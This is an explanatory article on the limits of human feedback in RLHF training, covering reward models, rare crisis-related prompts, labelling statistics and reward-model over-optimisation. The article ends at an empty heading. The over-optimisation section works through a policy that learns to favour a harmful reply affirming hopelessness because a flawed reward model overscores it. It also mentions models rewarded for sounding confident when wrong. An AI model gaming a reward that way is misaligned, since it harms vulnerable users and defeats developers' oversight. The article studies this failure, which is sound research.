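# Coverage limits of human feedback in reinforcement learning for assistant models

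## How human judgements train an assistant

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a language model, which on its own only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the assistant to produce answers that the second model predicts people will prefer.

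Training on human judgements is appealing because nobody has to write down what makes an answer good. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one. But people can only judge a limited number of answers. A published collection may cover tens or hundreds of thousands of prompts (the messages that users send), and a popular assistant receives far more kinds of message than that. Some are rare but matter a great deal, such as a message from a person in a mental health crisis or a parent whose child has swallowed something. The assistant's response to these messages depends partly on feedback about other subjects.

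### One message, before any comparison

A person might tell an assistant that they have not slept properly for weeks and can't see the point of carrying on. The message never mentions suicide, so a reader has to notice the risk.

A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text, where it learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. This objective does not favour kind or careful replies. Given the late-night message, a purely pretrained model might continue it in the writer's voice, produce a sympathetic or vicious forum reply, or turn it into the first page of a novel. A model's pretraining prior is the behaviour it would show from pretraining alone.

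The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write example answers to a set of prompts and the model trains to imitate them. If the examples include messages like this one, the model can learn the pattern directly. Otherwise, it still learns a more general pattern, roughly to reply to the writer in an assistant's tone and try to help. Liu and colleagues list two weaknesses of this stage: good examples are expensive, and qualities such as tone or safety rarely have a single correct answer.

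### Turning comparisons into scores

The developer now uses the fine-tuned model to generate two answers to the late-night message. Answer A acknowledges how hard this sounds, asks directly whether the person is thinking about suicide, and gives a crisis line. Answer B lists seven sensible tips for better sleep. In one comparison, a labeller (a person the developer pays to judge answers) prefers A.

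A reward model learns from many comparisons to give any answer a score. It is often a language model whose final layer the developer has swapped for one that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores, the probability that a labeller prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

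Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers A is about 0.73. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a gap of 3 would give about 0.95. Training minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. The labeller chose A, so the loss is 0.31. It would have been 1.31 if the labeller had chosen B, the sleep tips. Each training step raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's, and does so by more when the prediction was further off.

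The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves every prediction the same, so comparisons can't show that an answer is good in any absolute sense. Lambert stresses in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in practice, the chosen answer is often merely better than the alternatives shown. If both samples had been sleep tips, one of them would still have won.

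A binary choice also doesn't record the reason for it. A labeller who chose A because B overlooks a possible suicide risk leaves the same binary record as one who liked A's phrasing. Some labelling interfaces ask how strongly the labeller prefers one answer, for instance on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers have still reduced this to a binary signal before training the reward model. With many labellers per pair, the split in their votes would indicate the strength of the preference, but that costs more.

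### The training objective

In the last stage the assistant itself changes. Reinforcement learning treats it as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to answers. The policy receives a prompt and samples an answer, the reward model scores it, and training shifts probability towards answers that scored well. Apart from a change of letter, Liu and colleagues write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

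Here $x$ is a prompt and $\rho$ is the prompt set, or more exactly the distribution from which training draws prompts. The policy $\pi$ produces an answer $y$, and $r(x,y)$ is its score. The two $\mathbb{E}$'s are averages over prompts and over the policy's own answers. The starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is normally the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the policy now gives. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement.

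The penalty is included because the reward model is imperfect, and without a penalty the policy may find answers that score higher without being any better. The penalty's strength depends on $\beta$, which OpenAI set to 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early assistant model. At that value, making an answer a hundred times more likely than it was under the starting model incurs a penalty of $0.02 \times \ln 100$, or about 0.09 points of score, which is small next to the one-point gap between A and B. The penalty matters more where the scores barely differ. If every answer to the late-night message gets the same score, the best policy under this objective answers that message exactly as the starting model did.

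This stage needs no fresh human judgements. The labeller's choice of A over B reaches the policy only through the reward model's scores.

### Coverage of prompts, answers and judgements

Coverage means how far the feedback includes the prompts, answers and judgements that matter when people use the assistant. Any of the three can be poorly covered on its own, and improving coverage of one may do little for the others.

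Coverage of prompts concerns $\rho$ and the prompts for which people compared responses. The late-night message may be missing, or the data may contain only messages that mention suicide explicitly.

Labellers rank only the answers they are shown, but the policy can produce others. During reinforcement learning, it may drift towards answers unlike any they ranked, such as a warm reply that agrees that things are hopeless. The reward model still scores these answers. Developers try to limit this problem by collecting comparisons on answers from the model in training or a closely related one, a practice that Lambert considers necessary and poorly documented.

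The coverage of human judgements depends on who judges and what they can see. A contractor comparing two answers to a late-night message from someone in crisis reads only a few lines of text. The contractor doesn't know whether the writer is fifteen or has attempted suicide before, or what the writer did after reading the answer. A crisis counsellor might rank the same two answers differently, or reject both. Collecting ten thousand more such messages would not solve this if the same people judged them with the same information.

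### InstructGPT

OpenAI documented InstructGPT in enough detail to check each kind of coverage. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and used this training data:

| Stage | Prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What labellers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | Labellers 11,295; customers 1,430 | An example answer |
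| Reward model | 33,207 | Labellers 6,623; customers 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Customers | Nothing |

A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the comparisons outnumbered the prompts roughly tenfold.

The labellers were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI found through Upwork and Scale AI. They were not a random sample, because OpenAI screened them, partly on how well they spotted sensitive text and replied to sensitive prompts. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. To save money, OpenAI had only one labeller judge most comparisons. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and labellers chose independently, this would mean that each picked the more popular answer roughly 84%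 of the time, which is a Bradley-Terry gap of about 1.65 points. Labellers also could not see the context in which anyone would use the answer.

When producing training data, OpenAI's labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, OpenAI had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They could then favour a much more helpful but slightly less safe answer only outside high-stakes domains, and the instructions list therapy as one of those domains. The reward model was therefore trained on comparisons by labellers who put helpfulness first, and they might have rated an answer with seven competent sleep tips rather highly.

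On ordinary prompts, labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-size GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should draw only on text in the prompt, InstructGPT made up content at a rate of 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Its output was about a quarter less toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no less toxic without that request, and bias did not improve. A second group of labellers, who had produced no training data, favoured InstructGPT about as often as the first group did. This is some evidence that the model had not merely fitted the tastes of 40 people, though OpenAI hired both groups through the same vendors.

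InstructGPT had mixed results on prompts that its training data barely covered. The data were at least about 96% English and contained very little code, yet the model could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. Ouyang and colleagues support this with selected examples but give no measured rates. But the model sometimes accepted the premise of a question when it was false, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too few questions with false premises.

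The published results settle almost nothing about the late-night message. Labellers could flag an answer that encouraged, or failed to discourage, violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm, but such answers came up too rarely for OpenAI to find statistically significant differences between its models. The 85% preference rate is evidence about the tasks in the prompt set, of which 46% were writing new text and 8% were chat, and is very weak evidence about how the models respond to someone in crisis.

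### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use much of this sequence, but other models and automatic checks now do a good part of the work that InstructGPT's labellers did.

AI-generated feedback is one substitute for human judgements. In its basic form, a language model reads two answers, often together with a written principle (for example, to prefer the answer that takes a risk of self-harm seriously), and picks one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites work by Bai and colleagues from 2022 among the successes of this approach with language models. It makes judgements much cheaper, but it doesn't obviously widen their coverage, since the model judges from the same few lines of text as a human labeller.

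Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Cost is probably one reason some teams skip human data. Lambert treats a data contract of around $500,000 as one of the smaller ones.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report by the chipmaker NVIDIA on its own model, describes a supervised stage with over 18 million samples. The general chat prompts come from logs of real conversations, and other language models write the answers. For prompts related to self-harm, the developers use templates that encourage the use of suicide prevention helplines, and a classifier then filters the answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program or answer key checks each response. These include 121,000 mathematics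 tasks, 22,000 programming tasks and 135,000 multiple-choice questions. RLHF comes after that, followed by a second round of automatically checked tasks.

Written principles also shape the example answers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists about 135,000 safety samples, 45,000 in English and the rest machine-translated into six languages. The developers matched each prompt to a written response policy, and a model generated the answers under it. In such a scheme, someone decides in advance how to answer a type of message, and the examples follow that rule. The rule can put a helpline into every answer to an explicit message. The scheme also works for a message that only mentions sleep if someone matched the prompt to the right policy.

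Similarly, users supply many of the prompts used to train the open model Olmo 3, and models write many of the answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses part of Olmo 3's recipe, counts 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 preference pairs. WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, accounts for about 302,000 of the examples and 30,000 of the pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports replacing example answers from the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1.

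In some recent reports, tasks with checkable answers dominate the reinforcement learning. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists about 76,000 prompts for code, instruction following, mathematics and agent tasks, and does not list a separate stage for human comparisons. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), mathematics is the largest block, making up 23% or 28% of roughly 260,000 prompts, depending on the version.

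These tasks have little in common with the late-night message, for which no program can check the answer, so it matters whether the training carries over. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) includes a small test of this in medicine, using a base model with 8 billion parameters. A version trained only on 10,000 multiple-choice questions with automatically checked answers scored 24.2% on HealthBench, a benchmark of open-ended health conversations, against 22.1% for the base model. A second version, trained only on rubric scores, reached 63.7% (a rubric is a written list of criteria, often drawn up by specialists). On Medbullets, a set of closed medical questions, the second version scored 44.8%, against 64.5% for the first. The test covers only one small model, and HealthBench itself uses rubrics, which probably favors the rubric-trained version. That bias does not as easily explain why training on checked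 answers alone gained only about two points over the base model.

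## Why rare situations get little weight in training

RLHF maximises an average over all prompts. If the training data includes only a few messages like the late-night one, they have little influence on the finished assistant, even if labellers judge the answers well.

### Frequency times stakes

Split the prompts into one rare kind, which makes up a share $\alpha$ of the total, and all the rest. The training objective splits the same way:

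$$J(\pi) = \alpha\, J_{\text{rare}}(\pi) + (1-\alpha)\, J_{\text{rest}}(\pi)$$

Each $J$ on the right is the same objective, averaged over only that group of prompts. If a policy change improves $J_{\text{rare}}$ by $\Delta$ points, the whole objective rises by $\alpha\Delta$. A situation's influence is therefore its frequency times the possible change in reward.

A share of 0.05% is realistic. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI, and the company's later estimates for messages with signs of suicidal thinking are of the same order. In the earlier example, answer A scored one point more than the sleep tips. Ignoring the penalty, replacing the tips with A in every such conversation would raise the objective by 0.0005 points. Improving every other answer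 by 0.0005 points, which is too little for anyone to notice, would have the same effect.

A prompt's frequency matters because a model produces all its answers from one set of parameters, so improving one answer can make others worse, and because training ends after a limited number of steps. If 0.05% of prompts were of a rare kind, the 31,144 prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage would include about 16 of them. In principle, a policy that could instead adjust each answer separately would give the best available answer to every prompt, common or rare.

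Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give some evidence in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that improving a model on some prompts can make it worse on others. They trained a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model, and tracked its loss on 100 validation examples. The overall loss fell even though the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it began. Some of these increases may reflect ordinary failure to generalise rather than a trade-off between prompts.

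Comparisons don't produce score gaps large enough for high stakes to make up for low frequency. For an improvement on the 0.05% of prompts to count as much as a one-point improvement on every prompt, the gap between good and bad answers would have to be 2,000 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% chance that the labeller picks the better answer corresponds to a gap of 4.6 points, and a 99.9% chance to 6.9.

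The gap also depends on how predictably people choose, which is different from how much the choice matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone would choose the better answer in both cases, so the formula treats the two improvements as equally large.

No training method that uses only comparisons between answers to the same prompt can always pick the model a developer wants. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, where each model is better on one of them. Two developers might agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they want different models. Their comparisons would be identical, so the method must pick the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong one. The proof doesn't establish how often existing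 methods pick the wrong model.

Developers can instead give rare prompts more weight directly. Drawing them 100 times as often raises their share from 0.05% to just under 5%, and multiplying their loss by 100 has much the same effect on average. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) recommend something similar for collecting feedback. They say the examples should resemble those in actual use, with extra ones that are difficult for the reward model.

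Giving rare situations extra weight in training adds no information about them. Fifty comparisons copied 100 times count as much as 5,000 different ones, but they still contain only fifty judgements, and the model may learn their accidental features. Markov and colleagues saw something like this in a classifier they trained to detect harmful text. It could flag the phrase "all immigrants" on its own as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase were hateful.

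Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected these amounts for over 25,000 pairs, and labellers reported that each pair took roughly 6–10% longer. A version of DPO trained on the amounts produced the preferred response about as often as ordinary DPO (51.6% against 51.1%). It did better when each case was weighted by the amount (56.7% against 52.8%) and worse on questions of style, a trade-off a developer would want. But labellers will only offer a large amount to avoid a danger they notice. Someone who reads the late-night message as a question about sleep would offer very little to avoid the tips. The method's theoretical guarantee also assumes full coverage, meaning data on every prompt and every pair of answers.

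### How many labels one question needs

Weighting helps only if the labels are reliable enough. Suppose a developer wants to know whether it is better to respond to the rare kind of prompt by asking directly about suicide or by giving the sleep tips. The developer draws 100,000 prompts at random, of which about 50 are of this kind, and gets one label on each. Labellers choose the better answer 60% of the time, they err independently, and the developer accepts the majority choice.

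Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, limits the chance that the majority is wrong:

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le e^{-2T\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $T$ is the number of labels and $\varepsilon$ is the labellers' accuracy minus one half, which is 0.1. With 50 labels the bound is 0.37, which guarantees very little. The true chance of error is about 8%, and the bound is higher because it holds for any set of independent labels. Getting the bound below 1% takes $\ln(100)/0.02$, or 231 labels after rounding up. Only one random prompt in 2,000 is of the right kind, so finding 231 of them takes about 462,000 random prompts. A developer who can recognise such prompts and collect them directly needs labels on only 231.

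Accuracy strongly affects how many labels are needed because it enters the calculation as a square. At 75% accuracy, 37 labels are enough. This is one argument for paying a few careful specialists rather than many hurried contractors.

The calculation also assumes that one answer is right for the whole category. A message that hints at suicide may come from a teenager, a recently bereaved person, a nurse worried about a patient or a novelist, and the best response differs. If the category contains 20 equally common situations, and labels on one reveal nothing about the others, the developer has to settle 20 questions:

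| Labeller accuracy | Situations in the category | Labels needed | Random prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 231 | 462,000 |
| 75% | 1 | 37 | 74,000 |
| 60% | 20 | 4,620 | 9.2 million |
| 75% | 20 | 740 | 1.5 million |

Even then, a 1% chance of error on each question means up to an 18% chance of at least one mistake among the 20. At 60% accuracy, bringing the overall chance below 1% would take 381 labels per situation, or 7,620 in all. Real situations are not equally common, and one that makes up 1% of the category would need about 46 million random prompts by itself.

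These figures are probably too pessimistic for a real reward model, which can generalize to some extent from one situation to another. How much it generalizes has to be measured, and random sampling gives the developer few examples of rare situations to test it on.

### Scarce feedback and misleading feedback

The arithmetic so far depends on labellers being right more often than wrong. If they choose the better answer only 40% of the time, then by the same inequality, the majority of 231 labels is wrong with at least 99% probability.

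A developer could not detect the problem from the labels alone. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer the sleep tips. The tips may be better, with labellers right 60% of the time, or worse, with labellers right 40% of the time. Another million labels from the same people would fit both explanations equally well. More labels help when feedback is scarce, but when it is misleading they only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

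Casper and colleagues give several reasons to expect misleading feedback. Models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and people may reward that confidence. Annotators who must select text that meets certain constraints can converge on evasive answers. In one study they cite, human evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in summaries, even with unlimited time.

Shared mistakes make feedback less reliable even when labellers are right on average. Suppose any two labellers' errors have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because they read the same instructions. By the usual formula for the variance of an average, averaging 231 of their labels is then about as precise as averaging 10 independent ones, and adding more labels from the same pool barely helps.

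A developer needs evidence from outside the pool to detect misleading feedback, such as a specialist's review of the same answers or information about what later happened to users. When specialists disagree, a review may not settle which answer is better.

### Gaikwad's bounds

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) tries to express misleading feedback as a formula. The working paper invites revision, and it describes simulations but reports no results from them. Its bounds are useful for thinking about scarcity, but they don't cover the misleading case as the paper defines it.

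The setup has three parameters. A share $\alpha$ of prompts is "hard", and on these prompts labels lean away from 50/50 by $\varepsilon$. The third parameter, $\gamma$, is the average reward lost by following the wrong policy on the hard prompts. The learner has to work out which of two possible worlds it is in. The worlds have the same rewards on easy prompts but opposite best answers on hard ones. (Labels on the easy prompts are coin flips, which is an odd choice, since people usually judge ordinary prompts better than difficult ones.)

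Gaikwad's lower bound states that after $n$ queries, any learner still loses at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\, e^{-n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)}, \qquad \kappa(\varepsilon) = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\varepsilon) \approx 8\varepsilon^2 \text{ for small } \varepsilon$$

in at least one of the worlds. For the upper bound, Gaikwad adds an oracle that flags the hard prompts. A majority vote on flagged prompts then brings the expected loss down to a target $\eta$ with

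$$Q \le \frac{1}{2\alpha\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{\gamma}{\eta}$$

queries. Both requirements grow as $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$, so halving the frequency doubles the need and halving the labellers' edge quadruples it. With $\alpha$ at 0.05%, $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and a target of 1% of $\gamma$, the lower bound asks for at least about 79,000 queries and the upper bound for at most about 461,000. The second number is the Hoeffding example again, before rounding up to whole labels.

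The trouble is in the label model. Gaikwad states that on hard prompts the label favours the truly better answer with probability $\frac{1}{2}+\varepsilon$ in one world and $\frac{1}{2}-\varepsilon$ in the other. But the better answer also switches between the worlds, so the two reversals cancel. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the chance that a label favours answer A is:

| | World where A is better | World where B is better |
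|---|---|---|
| Label model as stated | 60% | 60% |
| Label model used in the proofs | 60% | 40% |

Under the stated model, labels look the same in both worlds, so no learner can tell them apart. A learner that has to choose between the two policies will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds, however many labels it collects. The upper bound doesn't hold for this kind of misleading feedback, because the majority vote picks A in both worlds. An oracle that flags the hard prompts doesn't help either, because it doesn't show which way the labellers are wrong.

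The proofs use the second row, where labellers are right 60% of the time in both worlds and feedback is merely noisy. The derivations therefore apply to scarce feedback, where more labels eventually settle the question.

Gaikwad also describes both bounds as numbers of queries, but in the proofs they are numbers of prompts drawn. The procedure behind the upper bound requests a label only when the oracle flags a prompt, so it draws about 461,000 prompts but labels only 231. The lower bound assumes that hard prompts turn up at their natural rate, so it doesn't limit a developer who can seek them out.

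### Finding the rare cases

A developer can collect rare cases by sending people to look for them, having a model write them, or letting a model pick likely ones out of the logs.

The case for having people search for rare examples is older than RLHF. Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, studied classifiers that keep advertisements off objectionable web pages. They compared this kind of search with active learning, in which the current model chooses the examples for people to label, typically those it is least certain about. When one page in 10,000 was a target, neither active learning nor random sampling reliably found any in 10,000 draws. Classifiers trained on equal numbers of target and ordinary pages, which people might supply by searching, did far better.

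Even at milder ratios, active learning left whole groups of target pages unexplored for long stretches because the classifier rated them as ordinary with high confidence. A reward model could make the same mistake by confidently treating the late-night message as a question about sleep. Casper and colleagues also caution that measures of a deep network's confidence can be unreliable.

Searching for examples needn't be very expensive. On one dataset, Attenberg and Provost found it worthwhile until a found example cost about eight times as much as a label, and in their commercial work it cost about twice as much. But they simulated searchers by drawing at random from pages already known to be targets, whereas real searchers find the cases they think of. Attenberg and Provost saw an extreme form of this bias with automatic filters, such as lists of phrases. The filters skewed the test data as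 well as the training data, so testing couldn't reveal what they had missed.

Active selection works much better once a model can roughly identify the target. Markov and colleagues started their harmful-text classifier with 6,000 labelled public examples, then ran three rounds of selection. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 real prompts, and people labelled about 2,000 of them, a mix of random prompts, high-scoring prompts and prompts with uncertain classifications. Self-harm made up 1.85% of the selected prompts, against 0.09% under random sampling. Across all the categories, the gain was 10- to 22-fold. The same technique could supply prompts for comparisons, though people would still have to judge the answers well.

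Synthetic prompts can get this process started. Markov and colleagues found few public examples of self-harm text, so they had GPT-3 write some from templates that varied the narrator, setting and style. At least one template also excluded the most obvious keywords. But adding a set of generated text without human labels, twice the size of their labelled data, made the classifier worse. Real examples helped most. Adding 60,000 labelled prompts from actual use raised the score for detecting self-harm from 0.086 to 0.621, where 1 is perfect.

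Researchers have also applied active selection to comparisons. Liu and colleagues describe this as an experimental design problem of choosing, with a limited budget, which pairs of answers people should judge and which people should judge them. They add that many methods rely on simplified approximations of the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how good these approximations are.

Results so far conflict on whether selection methods beat random choice. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested one method on models of up to 7 billion parameters and found almost no gain in win rate over random choice, while each cycle took about 20 times as long. The method's clearest benefit was preventing some training runs from collapsing with one fragile 2-billion-parameter model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports gains from choosing pairs with a large difference in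 quality, but several earlier methods did worse than random choice. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports consistent improvements over existing baselines.

This disagreement is mostly about average efficiency, so it has limited bearing on rare situations. Oh and colleagues selected from a fixed pool of prompts, and no selection method can choose a prompt outside the pool. Their win rates also average over prompts, so a large improvement on 0.05% of them would hardly change the average.

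Each of these remedies depends on somebody knowing what to look for. Someone has to describe the situation to searchers, write the templates, or give a classifier a definition and examples. Markov and colleagues defined self-harm content as text that graphically describes or shows support for self-harm. The late-night message does neither, so even a classifier that applied the definition perfectly would miss it.

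Random sampling doesn't require developers to describe a situation in advance, which is a good reason to keep some of it, as Markov and colleagues did, but it finds rare situations slowly. If a situation makes up 1% of a category that is itself 0.05% of prompts, a developer would have to read about 600,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of finding at least one example, and would still have to notice that it was more than a question about sleep.

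## How the reward model scores unfamiliar cases

The reward model scores every answer the policy produces during reinforcement learning, and the policy learns from those scores whether or not any human comparison supports them.

### A score for every answer

A reward model has no separate output to flag a message unlike anything in its training data. It will score answers to the late-night message even if nobody ever compared answers to such a message, and that score will depend on patterns from other subjects. If people who asked about cooking or code liked well-organised answers, the seven sleep tips may get a high score because they are well organised too.

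A low score doesn't show that a case is unfamiliar to the reward model, because training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that the overall level of the scores can differ arbitrarily from one prompt to the next.

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from training, counting how often the answer the labeller chose gets the higher score. But these comparisons come from the same prompts, labellers and answer-writing models as the training data, so a situation missing from one set is usually missing from the other. Even if 0.05% of the held-out comparisons concern messages like the late-night one, a reward model that gets all of them wrong loses only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy.

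### Equal accuracy, different scores

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much reward models can differ despite similar accuracy on held-out data. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 per size and task.

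The 25 reward models tested by Eisenstein and colleagues were about equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% on assistant conversations, with standard deviations below one percentage point. The researchers then had each reward model pick the best of 16 sampled answers. Two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size.

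As a policy was trained against one of the reward models, the others agreed less and less on how to rank its answers, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak. The comparisons had determined how the reward models scored familiar answers, but much of how they scored unfamiliar ones depended on chance differences in pretraining.

### Results by category

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how much accuracy varies by subject. It contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished messages from real users. In most categories the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table gives results for the top-ranked reward model and for a general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge.

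| Category | What should score highest | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | The answer that stays on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Safety | The answer that declines a request it should decline | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Factuality | The answer without errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Ties | All correct answers, at similar scores | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Mathematics | The correct solution | 77.6 | 89.8 |
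| Precise instructions | The answer that obeys a constraint | 66.3 | 61.9 |

The reward model made only about 15 mistakes on the 450 safety prompts, but this category barely tests the skill that the late-night message requires. Each item compares one answer that declines with three that comply, and Malik and colleagues kept the benchmark conservative where users might disagree about the right behaviour. The late-night message doesn't call for a refusal, and the hard part is noticing the risk.

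The training data also affected the categories differently. One of two public collections of comparisons helped more with safety and focus, and the other helped more with factuality.

A reward model that scores well on a benchmark doesn't always produce a good policy. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models and found that those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies, while some high-scoring reward models produced much worse ones. Performance dropped most when the reward model and the policy had different base models, but it also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning.

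In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA used a reward model with 72 billion parameters, trained on 82,000 comparisons, that scored 95% on the original RewardBench. They report that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse, because the scores were inaccurate or misleading, but they don't give measurements of how often this happened. Anthropic also found that its preference model (another name for a reward model) was poorly calibrated on dilemmas that arise in agent work.

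Wang and colleagues responded by using only prompts from the reward model's own dataset. They also removed mathematics, because including it had lowered a competition benchmark score by about 2%. This is a sensible way to keep training stable, but any situation missing from the comparisons is then also missing from reinforcement learning. The assistant's behaviour in such a situation depends on earlier training and on whatever carries over from other prompts.

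### Over-optimisation

Training shifts a policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly, and some of those answers score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Training therefore favours mistakes that inflate the score over other mistakes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which raising the learned reward lowers the true one.

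Suppose the starting model answers the late-night message in one of three ways. It gives sleep tips 90% of the time, asks about suicide and offers a crisis line (answer A) 9.9% of the time, and warmly agrees that things are hopeless 0.1% of the time. The reward model correctly scores the sleep tips at 0.5 and answer A at 1.5. The third reply has a true value of −2, but the reward model scores it at 2.5 because warm answers did well on other prompts.

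Under the training objective from the first section, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the score, and rescales the results to add up to one. A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and therefore harder optimisation:

| Penalty $\beta$ | Sleep tips | Answer A | Hopeless reply | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
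| Starting model | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 43% | 3% | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 62% | 18% | 1.47 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 2% | 39% | 59% | 2.06 | −0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 2.50 | −1.98 |

At first the policy replaces sleep tips with answer A, and the true value rises with the score. As fewer sleep tips remain to replace, more and more of the remaining gain in score has to come from giving the hopeless reply more often. The score keeps rising while the policy becomes worse than the model it started from. Held-out comparisons would give little warning, because only about one pair in 500 drawn from the starting model contains the hopeless reply.

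This differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert explains that here the policy does get better at earning the score, but the score is the wrong target.

Researchers can rarely measure true quality at this scale, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimised policies against those. The gold score rose and then fell. In their reinforcement learning runs it followed the curve

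$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on things like the reward model's size and the amount of comparison data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and the whole gain is gone at $d = e^{a/b}$. So whatever the constants, a policy that has moved to $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the peak's KL divergence is back where it started in gold score.

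Larger policies did better overall, but their gold scores peaked at a similar divergence. How far a policy can safely move on a given amount of comparison data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that Gao and colleagues varied the dataset size but found no explicit law for its effect.

Doing without a reward model may not avoid the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested methods that do this, such as DPO, using GPT-4 to judge quality. The same form of curve fitted the results well.

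Sources disagree about whether a KL penalty reduces over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that it gave no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, but Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimisation at the same distance. Even if Gao and colleagues are right, a penalty can help by keeping the policy from moving past the distance where the gold score peaks, provided the developer can tell where that is. Nemotron-Cascade used no KL penalty and relied on a large reward model and familiar prompts.

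### Ensembles

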